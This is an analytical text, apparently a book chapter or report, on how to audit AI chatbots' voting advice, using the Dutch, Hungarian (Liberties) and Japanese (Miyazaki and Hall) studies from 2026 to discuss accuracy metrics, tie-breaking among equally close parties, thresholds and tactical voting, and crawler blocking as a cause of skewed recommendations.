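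Random errors of this kind should mostly go in both directions. If a chatbot can't distinguish JA21 from the PVV, it should recommend JA21 to some PVV profiles and the PVV to some JA21 profiles. Parties at the ends of a scale have a slight advantage, because an error can't move a voter past them to another party. But crowding doesn't explain why one large party would gain many of its neighbours' profiles and lose few of its own. An auditor can check for this imbalance with a table that has a row for each profile's party and a column for each recommended party.

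Top-three accuracy, a more lenient measure, is the share of profiles for which the correct party is among the chatbot's first three. Three parties drawn at random from 15 would include the correct one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a single guess, so a chatbot has to beat a higher baseline.

The Dutch authority asked the chatbots for three parties, but its best-known figures concern first place. If the chatbots usually listed the CDA second or third for its own profiles, they matched those profiles to the party but ranked a competitor higher. Al Jazeera reports that they "almost never suggested" the CDA or DENK, which would be a more serious failure if it applies to all three places.

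Top-three accuracy still gives every miss the same weight. Distance lost is the voter's distance to the recommended party minus the voter's distance to the closest party. It works like Atkinson and Saproza's congruence missed. With StemWijzer's method, the distance can be the number of statements that the voter and the party answer differently. Suppose a voter differs from party P on 4 of 30 statements, from Q on 5, from R on 6, from S on 13 and from T on 22. Three chatbots advise this voter.

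| Chatbot's top three, in order | P first? | P in top three? | Distance lost by choosing the first party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, R | No | Yes | 1 |
| T, P, S | No | Yes | 18 |
| Q, R, S | No | No | 1 |

All three chatbots score zero for first place. Top-three accuracy favours the chatbot that recommends T, the worst party for this voter, over the one that puts Q and R first, although Q and R are almost as good as P. A random choice among the five parties would lose 6 statements on average, so the advice to choose T is much worse than chance.

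Measuring distance lost would help to interpret the Dutch result. A JA21 profile sent to the PVV may lose little, because the two parties agree on a lot, but a CDA profile sent there would presumably lose much more. In the first-place figures, each counts as one error. In its later report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses a map of the political landscape to show how far the advice deviates on average from the profiles. This comes closer to measuring distance lost, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

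A low distance lost doesn't rule out bias either. If a chatbot settled every near-tie in favour of the PVV, each voter would lose almost nothing, but the party would take many recommendations from nearby parties. Auditors therefore need distance lost to judge the harm to voters, and they need to compare each party's share of the recommendations with its share under the key to judge whether the advice favours any party.

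### Two VAAs, two answers

The Dutch authority contrasts chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, whose methods it regards as balanced and open to checking. But the two tools can recommend different parties to the same person, even when they assign the same positions to that person and the parties. They use different statements, and StemWijzer offers three answers to each one while Kieskompas offers five.

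A voter might moderately agree with three statements, while Party X completely agrees with all three and Party Y moderately agrees with two and is neutral on the third. If the only options are "agree", "disagree" and "neither", the voter gives the same answer as X on three statements and as Y on two, so X is the better match. On a five-point scale with city-block distance, the voter is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 away from X and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 away from Y, so Y is the better match.

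This is less of a problem for profiles that copy a party's answers exactly. Such a voter agrees with the party on every statement, so the VAA that supplied the answers would rank it first, or tied with another party that answered identically. The authority's finding about exact matches is therefore hard to dismiss by criticising either tool's formula. The finding is weaker if the authority varied some of the answers to make many profiles for each party. If two parties differ on only four of 30 statements, changing three of those four answers in one party's profile makes it a better match for the other party. The auditor therefore has to run every altered profile through the VAA again before calling a recommendation wrong.

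Results should also be reported separately for each VAA. If the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA dominated equally in profiles built from StemWijzer and from Kieskompas, the choice of statements would be an unlikely cause. If they dominated in only one set, the auditor should examine that questionnaire before attributing the pattern to the chatbots.

A test with real voters, who match no party exactly, should first measure how often the two VAAs agree. Several hundred people could fill in both questionnaires and then describe their views to a chatbot. If StemWijzer and Kieskompas ranked the same party first for only 60 per cent of them, a chatbot could not reasonably be faulted for agreeing with StemWijzer no more often than that. A party that came close to the top in either VAA would belong in the defensible set.

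## Hungary, 2026: a new party, and reasons to vote beyond policy

If a test profile copies one party's answers exactly, there is little room to argue about which party fits it best. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, used only such profiles when it tested chatbot advice before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. ChatGPT and Gemini usually recognised the profile of Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, who had governed for 16 years, but mostly failed to recognise that of Tisza, Péter Magyar's new party, which won more than two thirds of the seats.

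### Five profiles and two questions

Liberties published its first results in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), five days before the vote. The researchers used party positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA, to make one profile for each of the five parties with a national list: Fidesz, Tisza, the centre-left Democratic Coalition (DK), the radical-right Mi Hazánk and the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP).

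The researchers gave each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and asked either whom the user should vote for in the upcoming elections or what percentage of the user's views matched each party. They ran each combination of profile, chatbot and question ten times, which produced 200 responses (5 × 2 × 2 × 10). They started a clean session each time so that the chatbot could not draw on earlier runs. Two people coded the responses independently.

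The preliminary report covers the Tisza and Fidesz profiles. The table shows the results for the question about whom to vote for, as percentages of ten runs.

| Chatbot and profile | Named the right party as the main option | Mentioned Tisza | Included parties not standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 10 | 70 | 100 |
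| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 100 | 50 | 90 |

Only Gemini gave an explicit recommendation, and only for the Fidesz profile. The other responses were analyses that steered the user towards certain parties, sometimes after a refusal to say whom to vote for. ChatGPT presented DK as the closest match in half of its responses to the Tisza profile. Liberties writes that the systems consistently identified the Fidesz profile, which is true of Gemini, but ChatGPT did so in only five of ten runs.

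Liberties published the full study in July. According to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, the study reports a 90 per cent failure rate for ChatGPT on the Tisza profile, while the preliminary figures imply 100 per cent, a difference of one response in ten runs. Across both chatbots, 96 per cent of responses mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

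When the researchers asked for percentages, ChatGPT never gave one for Tisza, even when the profile was Tisza's own. The next table shows how often each party received a percentage, with the two profiles combined.

| Party | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 0 | 90 |
| Fidesz | 90 | 95 |
| DK | 90 | 100 |
| Mi Hazánk | 70 | 45 |
| MKKP | 5 | 40 |

Gemini also gave a percentage every time for Momentum, a liberal party that wasn't standing.

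The percentages varied between runs of the same prompt. ChatGPT estimated that the Fidesz profile matched the Socialist party MSZP by 25–35 per cent in one run and by 60–70 per cent in another. On a questionnaire of 40 statements, a 35-point change is equivalent to 14 statements switching between agreement and disagreement.

Liberties also faults Gemini for sometimes placing almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite their clear differences. But two parties that each disagree with Fidesz on 15 of 30 statements are equally far from it, even if they disagree with it on different statements and so are far from each other. Gemini's equal percentages were wrong only if Voksmonitor's own calculation gave unequal ones, and the preliminary report doesn't include that calculation.

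### What ten runs of one profile can support

Ten runs per text are enough to show that the chatbots treated these two texts differently. ChatGPT recognised the Tisza profile in none of its ten runs and the other profile in five. If it had been equally likely to recognise either, a gap at least that wide would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Gemini recognised one profile once and the other all ten times, and the equivalent figure is far below 1 per cent. The success rates themselves are much less certain. ChatGPT's true rate for the Tisza text could still be as high as 30 per cent.

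However, the study provides little evidence about how the chatbots treat Tisza voters with different views, because all ten runs used the same ones. Suppose the profile included support for adopting the euro, and ChatGPT strongly associated that policy with DK. Voters who opposed the euro but agreed with Tisza on nearly everything else might then get the right advice. Repeating the original prompt a thousand times would measure very precisely how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but it wouldn't show whether those voters get better advice.

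Running ten different Tisza profiles once each would have been more informative for the same effort. The researchers could have changed a few answers each time, as long as Voksmonitor still ranked Tisza clearly first. The evidence so far supports only the claim that ChatGPT redirected one complete and exact set of Tisza-aligned views. Liberties makes the broader claim that ChatGPT has a bias that systematically redirects voters with such views.

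That is still a serious failure, because an exact copy of a party's views should be the easiest case. Real supporters disagree with their party on some issues, so their views identify the party less clearly.

The preliminary figures don't show how much worse the wrong recommendations were as policy matches. If DK and Tisza differed on only three statements, recommending DK instead of Tisza would give only a slightly worse match. The researchers could calculate the difference from the positions they already had.

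### Where Tisza's positions came from

An exact copy is only as reliable as the positions it copies. For the 2024 European election, the anti-corruption group K-Monitor, which makes Voksmonitor, sent the parties 40 questions. According to Daily News Hungary, Tisza and the other active parties answered, but Fidesz did not, so K-Monitor inferred its positions from its public statements and its measures in government.

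For 2026, Liberties says only that Voksmonitor provided the sets of positions, from a draft questionnaire dated 16 March. If K-Monitor used the same procedure as in 2024, the two profiles came from different kinds of evidence. The Fidesz profile would summarise public statements and laws, which language models also learn from. The Tisza profile would consist of private answers to a questionnaire, perhaps including some on matters the party had rarely discussed in public. A chatbot could then recognise Fidesz more easily, even if it had been trained on as much text about Tisza.

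Using the draft kept the chatbots from looking up the answers, because Voksmonitor was not yet public when the researchers ran their prompts on 23 and 24 March. But if K-Monitor later corrected a position or dropped a statement, the profiles would not exactly match the published tool.

### Why a new party is hard to place

Tisza won 30 per cent of the vote in its first major election, the European election of June 2024, according to Medián (2026), a Hungarian polling firm. By April 2026, 47 per cent of those who had voted for other parties in 2024 intended to vote for Tisza. Few of them came from Fidesz, as only 6 per cent of its 2024 voters had switched. Many opinions that fitted Tisza in 2026 had therefore appeared in models' training text as the opinions of people who supported DK, Momentum and other opposition parties.

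In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, Rónay argues that the models were still working from this older party system and did not favour Orbán as such. They had some fifteen years of government communications, news and analysis about Fidesz, and much less about Tisza. The many mentions of parties that weren't standing fit this explanation well. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, which Liberties published before the vote, Arning (2026) also finds no sign that anyone intended the distortion.

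Old training data can't be the whole explanation, at least for Gemini. It mentioned Tisza in 70 per cent of its responses to the Tisza profile and gave the party a percentage in 90 per cent of cases, so it had information that the party existed and mattered. That information may have included Tisza's name and poll ratings but few of its policies.

Crowding could also have contributed, since several opposition parties competed for similar voters, while only Mi Hazánk was near Fidesz on the right. The DK profile could help separate these explanations, because DK is an older party but also one of the crowded opposition parties. If the chatbots recognised DK as reliably as Fidesz, Tisza's newness would be the more likely cause.

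A test by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz suggests that the form of the question matters too. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes how its journalists asked four chatbots whom to vote for on 12 April given a concern taken from a campaign message, such as the claim that Brussels would take away pension payments. ChatGPT and Copilot repeated no inaccurate claims from Fidesz's messages, but ChatGPT made an error in one response about Tisza's messages and Copilot made errors in five. Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight responses.

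ChatGPT therefore had some information about the campaign. Lakmusz's example named the country and the date, while Liberties' question mentioned only "the upcoming elections". The added detail may have prompted the chatbot to use recent information. An auditor could test this by adding the date and the list of five parties to the Liberties prompt. If ChatGPT then recognised the Tisza profile, the main fault would be in its list of parties.

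New parties cause similar trouble for the people who build answer keys. Tisza had never contested a national parliamentary election before 2026 (Pieńkowski, 2026, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*). It had no voting record in the National Assembly and no earlier national manifesto to compare with its current one. Its members of the European Parliament had voted since 2024, but mostly on matters that a national government doesn't decide. Experts had to judge the party from its leader's speeches and a short campaign history. Gatti found that the gap between euandi and coded manifestos is wider for new parties, which suggests that such difficulties affect the measurements.

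Asking a new party directly avoids the need for a record, but the party may not have settled its policy on every issue. A questionnaire could then lead it to take a position it did not have before. *The Policy Positioning Tool for Political Parties*, by Habben Jansen, Scheltens and colleagues, is a guide to helping parties take positions on public issues, which suggests that some parties lack them. A party that unites former supporters of several others also has a reason to stay vague. Medián found that Tisza had attracted about an eighth of former Fidesz voters as well as much of the old opposition, and these groups may have agreed on little except the need for a new government. If Tisza answered "neutral" to many statements, its profile would contain fewer clues for a chatbot to use.

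### When the closest party is below the threshold

In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Liberties' summary of the full study, Simon criticises the chatbots for ignoring strategic voting, local contests and possible coalitions. Matching voters to parties by policy also leaves these out. In Hungary, a party needs 5 per cent of the vote to win seats from its national list, so the party closest to a voter's views may not get into parliament.

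Suppose three parties, P, Q and R, compete for 100 seats. Those above a 5 per cent threshold share the seats in proportion to their votes. A voter is closest to P, nearly as close to Q and far from R.

| Party | Distance from voter | Share in the polls | Seats if the polls are right | Seats if P's supporters vote for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 48% | 49 | 51 |
| R | 20 | 49% | 51 | 49 |

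The proximity rule recommends P. But if all of P's supporters follow that advice, P wins no seats and R governs. If they vote for Q instead, Q governs, and Q is only 2 points further from them than P is.

P might still do better than the polls suggest. If it reached 5 per cent by taking 2 points from Q, the two parties together would have 51 seats and could form a coalition, perhaps at a distance of 5 from the voter. Let q be the probability that P passes the threshold. Judged by distance from the government, voting for P is better for its supporters as a group only if

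5q + 20(1 − q) < 6

This requires q to exceed 14/15, or about 93 per cent. A single voter almost never decides an election, but a chatbot may give the same advice to many people with similar views, so it makes sense to consider their votes together.

The tactical advice would change if the polls were different, even if every party's policies stayed the same. If Q had 60 per cent and R had 37, Q would govern either way, so P's supporters would lose little by voting for P and might help it grow. If P had 4.8 per cent and needed only a few more votes to give a P–Q coalition its majority, even someone closest to Q might sensibly vote for P.

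In Hungary, it was unclear before the election which parties would pass the threshold. Liberties says polls consistently gave DK no significant chance. However, Republikon (2026), a Hungarian research institute, put DK at 4 per cent in January among people who named a party and wrote that it still had a chance of getting in. The institute interviewed 1,000 people, of whom 27 per cent were undecided, so the sampling error on DK's figure was about 1.4 points either way. A survey from early February, reported in Telex's *Tisza maintains lead* (2026), suggested that DK could enter parliament, but it didn't. A chatbot that relied on these polls should have called DK's entry doubtful but not impossible.

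Opposition voters had another reason to unite in the constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins in a single round. Hungarians living in the country have one vote for a local candidate and one for a party list. Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, calls the electoral system "heavily distorting" and reports that Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, or 71 per cent, with 55.8 per cent of the domestic list vote. A voter closest to DK could vote for its list and for Tisza's local candidate, so a good answer to "whom should I vote for?" might name two parties.

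### Coalitions, competence and trust

Voting for a party that clears the threshold can also help produce a government the voter doesn't want. Suppose someone who cares mainly about lower taxes is closest to a small liberal party, but that party has promised to govern with socialists who would raise taxes. A larger conservative party might then be the better choice, even if it is further from the voter's views on most issues. This matters more in countries such as the Netherlands, where no party comes near a majority, than it did in Hungary in 2026.

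A policy scale also doesn't measure competence. Two parties may promise the same hospital reform, but a voter may believe only one can carry it out. In Hungary, a voter who preferred Tisza's policies could have chosen Fidesz for its experience in government. Another could have agreed more with Fidesz on policy but wanted it out of office after years of poor public services.

Trust in a party's commitment to democracy is even harder for an auditor to handle. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, counts the 2026 election among the most consequential in Hungary since the transition to democracy. Orbán had announced in 2014 that he was building an illiberal state. Someone who agreed with Fidesz on migration and taxes might still have voted against it to protect the courts and the press. A VAA can include a statement on judicial independence, but this records only what a party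 promises, not whether the promise is credible. With a proximity rule, agreement on enough other issues will also outweigh this one.

### Whether the answer key should include these reasons

One argument for a policy-only key is that other people can check it by comparing a party's position with its programme and recalculating the distance. No comparable procedure establishes which party is more competent. VAA makers are open about the limits of comparing policies. The Austrian tool wahlkabine.at's *Erläuterungen zur Umsetzung und Methodik* (2019) acknowledges that issues alone don't determine how people vote. Andrássy University Budapest's *Elindult a VOKSKABIN 2026* (2026), about a second Hungarian VAA, says its makers don't aim to decide for the voter.

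Tactical advice can also make its own predictions come true. If chatbots steer everyone away from parties at 3 per cent, those parties will have trouble reaching 5 per cent, and a new party will suffer most because it starts with no votes. The advice would also depend on which polls the chatbot used. Political Capital writes that government-aligned polls in Hungary offered Fidesz's leadership "reassurance instead of diagnosis". And a chatbot that decided for itself which parties were democratic would be taking a side on what many Hungarians saw as the main question of the campaign.

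The argument for including such reasons depends on what the user asked. The policy-only key suits a question like "What percentage of my views matches each party?" But someone who asks "Whom should I vote for?" wants to know what to do, and a 5 per cent threshold can change the answer even if their policy views stay the same. A friend who knew about the threshold and didn't mention it would be giving poor advice. Arning warns that people with Tisza's views might waste their votes on parties unlikely to enter parliament.

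Liberties asked both questions but judged the answers against the same profiles. This makes no difference for the Tisza profile, because Tisza was both the exact match and one of the two largest parties, so ChatGPT's failure counts against it under either answer key. The keys can conflict for the DK profile. A chatbot that recommended Tisza because DK might miss the threshold would be wrong under the policy-only key, but Simon criticises the chatbots for neglecting this kind of reasoning.

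The better solution is to let the voter decide which of these reasons count. A warranted recommendation has to follow from the voter's stated views, which can include "I don't want to waste my vote" or "I would never support a party that I don't trust with the courts". If the voter gives a reason like these, the key should include it and state a rule for applying it, such as excluding any party below 5 per cent in the average of recent polls. If the voter hasn't mentioned any, the chatbot can ask, or it can give the policy match and state the relevant facts about the election separately.

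For the DK profile, a good answer would name DK as the closest party, add that recent polls put it near or below the threshold, and name the closest party that seemed certain to enter parliament. An auditor could check the match against Voksmonitor, the threshold against the electoral law, and the forecast against the polls available that day. The voter would still judge whether Fidesz or Tisza could be trusted with power, and the auditor should give the chatbot no credit for making that judgement.

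## Japan, 2026: when several parties fit the voter equally well

Each Hungarian profile copied one party's answers, so only one party could be the right match. When a voter mentions only one issue, however, several parties may hold the same position on it. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested chatbots with this kind of voter in the week before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026. The chatbots recommended the Japanese Communist Party to many voters with a left-wing opinion, even when other parties agreed with the voter just as fully.

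### One opinion and eleven parties

The prime minister called the election only four days before the start of a 13-day campaign, so voters had little time to compare parties, and some turned to chatbots. Komine and Hamada (2026) report in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, roughly 4,700 questions about the election in January alone.

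Miyazaki and Hall studied the proportional part of the election, where people vote for a party in one of eleven regional blocks. Tactical voting matters less there than it did in Hungary. Each prompt listed eleven parties and asked the chatbot to search the web and name one for a man or woman in an urban or rural part of one of the blocks. In 24 of the 25 versions, the voter also gave an opinion on the policy that mattered most to them, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement for each of twelve issues. One voter, for example, wanted to keep Article 9, the part of the constitution that renounces war, because amending it could lead to war. The control version gave no opinion.

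This makes 2 × 2 × 11 × 25 = 1,100 prompts. Miyazaki and Hall sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X. They ran GPT-4o Mini on five days and the others on seven, for a total of 36,300 queries. Many of these queries are repeats, and their political variety is limited to 24 opinions, each in a single wording.

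The voter's opinions had a much larger effect than anything else in the prompt. Miyazaki and Hall report swings of 50 to 98 percentage points, although some opinions changed how often particular parties were recommended by much less. Supporting constitutional amendment raised recommendations of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 50 to 68 points over the control, and opposing it raised recommendations of the Communist Party by 37 to 98 points. Women got LDP recommendations 0.5 to 7 points less often than men with the same opinions. The advice depended mostly on what the voter said, which is reassuring, but if only views should count, gender should make no difference.

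When the voter gave no opinion, the chatbots showed no general preference for the left. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the LDP in 41 to 50 per cent of cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name any party in 55 and 66 per cent of cases respectively. The Communist Party's share was 7.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and below 2 per cent for the rest. These prompts had no correct party because the voter had given no views. Refusing, or asking what the voter thinks, was therefore a better answer than naming the LDP.

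### The defensible set on two issues

Miyazaki and Hall's supplement lists the parties' answers to a questionnaire from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The questionnaire covers ten of the twelve issues, and on most of them the parties chose from a five-point scale. The table places the voter at the left end of the scale and gives each party's distance from the voter in steps.

| Distance | Voter opposes amending the constitution | Voter wants to phase out nuclear power |
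|---|---|---|
| 0 | Communists, Reiwa, Social Democrats | Communists, Reiwa, Social Democrats, Tax Cut Coalition |
| 1 | None | Centrist Reform |
| 2 | Centrist Reform, Sanseito | Sanseito |
| 3 | Team Mirai | Team Mirai |
| 4 | LDP, Ishin, Democratic Party for the People, Conservatives, Tax Cut Coalition | LDP, Ishin, Democratic Party for the People, Conservatives |

The defensible set on the constitution contains the Communists, the left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats. City-block distance, Euclidean distance and the directional rule all give this result, because the three parties chose the same answer and no party is further out. The next closest parties are two steps away, so the set is clearly separated from the rest.

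For nuclear power, it is less clear which parties should count as tied. Four are at distance zero from the voter, and the Centrist Reform Coalition is one step away because it answered that it was "somewhat close" to a phase-out. An auditor who allows for error in a one-line answer could reasonably include it. The coalition was also only weeks old, formed by a merger of the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, two of the parties in the manifesto-based tests, so a chatbot relying on older text might have overlooked it.

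If a voter holds both opinions, the Tax Cut Coalition drops out because it supports amending the constitution, but the other three parties are still tied at zero. Adding more left-wing opinions would hardly help break the tie. The Communists and the Social Democrats gave the same answer to nine of Yomiuri's ten questions, and on the tenth the Social Democrats were further left.

Two further questions would separate all three parties. The Social Democrats agreed with strengthening relations with China, while the Communists and Reiwa chose "neither". The Communists and the Social Democrats leaned towards admitting more foreign workers, and Reiwa again chose "neither". The AI should therefore recommend the Social Democrats to a voter who wants closer ties with China, the Communists to one who is neutral on China but would admit somewhat more foreign workers, and Reiwa to one who is neutral on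 both. None of the voters in the experiment said enough for the AI to make these distinctions.

### How the tie was broken

The supplement gives the effect of each opinion on how often the Communist Party is recommended. Adding this effect to the party's share in the control gives its approximate share among voters with that opinion. The table compares these shares, in per cent, with what the party would get if recommendations were divided equally among the parties at zero distance. Seven parties are at zero distance on the ban on corporate donations. Three are at zero distance on more foreign workers: the Communists, the Social Democrats and Centrist Reform, which tied for the most favourable answer.

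| | Keep the constitution | Phase out nuclear power | Ban corporate donations | Admit more foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33 | 25 | 14 | 33 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 55 | 75 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73 | 35 | 92 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 33 | 90 | 7 |
| Grok, web only | 99 | 92 | 99 | 0 |
| Grok, web and X | 98 | 67 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a thousand voters state only one opinion, that the constitution should stay as it is. The Communist Party, Reiwa and the Social Democrats fit them equally well, so an even split would send about 333 voters to each. Grok with access to X would send about 984 to the Communist Party and the other 16 to Reiwa and the Social Democrats. Each of the 984 recommendations is warranted, with a distance lost of zero, because no party is closer to what the voter said. But nothing in the voters' opinions or the parties' answers explains why the split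 is so uneven.

The answer key can't justify this skew, but the skew isn't strictly a bias either, because each recommendation agrees with a key that lists three parties. To call the total biased, an auditor has to add a rule for ties and defend it. An even split is a natural one because it treats parties with the same answer alike. It is what a chatbot would produce by drawing lots, and it gives each party j an expected number of recommendations of

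Eⱼ = Σ 1/kᵢ

where the sum covers the voters whose defensible set includes party j, and kᵢ is the number of parties in voter i's set. Someone could defend another rule, such as naming the tied party with the most seats. The important thing is that the rule should be public and should apply to every party.

Under the formula, the Communist Party would get about 23 per cent of the recommendations for the left-leaning statements on Yomiuri's ten issues. It got roughly 27 per cent from GPT-4o Mini, 49 from Gemini and 56 or 57 from GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. GPT-4o Mini's total looks almost fair only because it recommended the party far more often than the formula implies on some issues and less often on others.

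As with the Swiss data, the election result would be a poor substitute for this calculation, but it gives a sense of how far the advice was from how people voted. The Communists won 4.40 per cent of the proportional vote and four seats, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP halves number of seats in February 8 general election* (2026).

The same concentration appears on the right, although the paper's title doesn't suggest it. Five parties told Yomiuri that they agreed with amending the constitution, so an even split would give the LDP 20 per cent of the voters who support amendment. By the same calculation as before, the LDP got between 70 and 100 per cent, and Ishin, the Democratic Party for the People, the Conservatives and the Tax Cut Coalition got the rest. Four parties were tied for supporters of nuclear power, and the LDP got between 31 and 82 per cent of these voters, where an even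 split would give it 25. The chatbots seem to default to one party on each side, rather than favouring the Communists in particular.

Some recommendations were wrong even when any party in the defensible set counted as correct. On closer relations with China, the set is Ishin and the Social Democrats, yet GPT-5 Mini named the Communists in about 68 per cent of cases and Gemini did so in about 43 per cent, while both versions of Grok named the LDP in more than 60 per cent. For the voter who wanted defence spending above 2 per cent of GDP, every system named the LDP in at least 69 per cent of cases, although only Ishin had given that answer and the LDP had said spending should stay at about 2 per cent. GPT-4o Mini also recommended the LDP to about one in eight of the voters who wanted to keep the constitution as it is. These are errors under the key, although a party's cautious answer to a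 newspaper may understate what it plans to do.

The foreign workers column in the table shows both problems. The Communists were in the set but were hardly ever named. GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok named the LDP in more than 70 per cent of cases, even though the LDP had answered "neither". The voter's statement may have misled the models. The voter argued that companies were going bankrupt for lack of staff and that the economy needed foreign workers, which sounds more like a business lobby than a left-wing party.

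Social insurance shows the limits of the key. Every party that answered Yomiuri's question about higher contributions or lower benefits chose "neither", so the question can't distinguish between them. But the left-leaning voter wanted a system based on ability to pay, which Yomiuri hadn't asked about. The Communists got 77 per cent or more from every system except GPT-4o Mini. This could be sound advice based on something the questionnaire missed, but an auditor would need the manifestos to find out.

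### The open website and the blocked newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall trace the concentration on the Communist Party to what chatbots can find on the web. Anyone can read the party's website, including its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. But major Japanese news sites try to keep AI companies out with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated programs may collect a site's pages. A chatbot that finds plenty of Communist material and little independent reporting might come to treat the Communists as the obvious party for a left-wing voter.

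The party's site was the second most cited domain for GPT-5 Mini and for Grok searching only the web, and the third most cited for Grok with access to X. Party sites, mostly the Communists', were the main type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's replies. Gemini included a link in only 0.1 per cent of its replies, so its sources are unknown.

But the chatbots cited newspapers too. National newspapers were the main type of source in 48 per cent of replies from the web-only version of Grok and 41 per cent from the other version, and the business daily Nikkei was at or near the top of both lists. If a shortage of newspaper reporting caused the concentration, Grok should have been less affected than GPT-5 Mini, whose figure was 13 per cent. Grok was considerably more affected on the constitution and nuclear power. The chatbots may have had only headlines and summaries of the articles they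 cited, but they plainly had some newspaper material.

One reason is that robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association complains in its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) that its members' articles appeared as references in AI answers even though the sites had set up robots.txt. Miyazaki and Hall cite this statement as evidence of blocking. In their discussion, they describe the full exclusion of newspapers as what would happen if AI companies respected the restrictions. This fits their citation data better than their abstract's claim that the outlets "block AI crawlers".

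The citation counts also don't show whether a chatbot read a source before or after choosing a party. It may have already chosen the Communist Party and then looked up the party's website to write the explanation that the prompt asked for. Counting the links separately for each opinion would help a little. If the party's site appeared just as often in replies to right-leaning voters, for whom chatbots almost never chose the Communists, the choice could not have caused the citations.

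Miyazaki and Hall tested separately whether models can distinguish journalism from party publicity. They gave four models the addresses of 30 web pages and asked whether each page was news media or public relations, repeating the test 100 times with web search and 100 times without. The models labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time. Their labels for the parties' news pages varied widely, and some models labelled certain party pages as news in nearly every run. Web search did not consistently help.

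Akahata is hard to classify, as Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge, because it has the masthead, signed editorials and article format of an ordinary newspaper. "News media" is a defensible label. A party's own publication is also a good source for what the party wants, and Wahl-O-Mat likewise relies on German parties' own answers. A chatbot goes wrong if it consults one party's site but not its rivals', or if it accepts that party's account of how well the rivals would defend the constitution. The labelling test doesn't measure either problem.

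### Without web search, and with newer models

If the open website influenced the advice through web search, turning off search should weaken the pattern. On 11 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent the 1,100 prompts again to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the web-only version of Grok, once with web search and once without. Left-leaning opinions still made all four models recommend the Communist Party more often. Without search, the effect was about as large or slightly larger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok, and much smaller for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

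Six days later, they tested four models that were the newest at the time: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage-point increase in recommendations of the Communist Party for left-leaning opinions.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between 39 and 60 | Refused 96 of 100 prompts |

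The pattern persisted in newer models, including one from a fourth company, and in most cases without web access. These figures are less precise than those from the main experiment because each model answered only 100 prompts per condition. Of these, 48 had a left-leaning opinion, so a share of them near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points, and only four were controls. The models with web search could also find the election result, but that can't explain what GPT-5.4 and Claude answered without search, because their training data ended months before the election.

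Live web search is therefore not the main cause for most of these models, though it may well be for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Miyazaki and Hall take much the same view in their supplement, where they describe the link between left-leaning opinions and the Communist Party as apparently a structural feature of the models. In their abstract, however, they say they trace it to the information environment, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) goes further still and states that the results "are driven by which sources models can access".

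The explanation could still hold in another form, because models also learn from web pages during training. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 58 per cent of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20 per cent of left-leaning and 4 per cent of right-leaning ones. Outlets blocked it more often than the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, so blocking may affect what models learn more than what they can look up. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites.

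Neither study is about Japan, and the dates fit badly for GPT-4o Mini. Its training data end in October 2023, only two months after OpenAI told websites how to block its crawler. In September, just 23 per cent of the reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample blocked any AI crawler. Most of the news text available for training GPT-4o Mini must have been collected before the blocks, yet the model recommended the Communists to 75 per cent of the voters who opposed nuclear power. Decades of Akahata articles in the training data could have influenced the model whether or not other newspapers blocked crawlers. Testing this would require comparing how much text the training data contain about the Communists, Reiwa and the Social Democrats.

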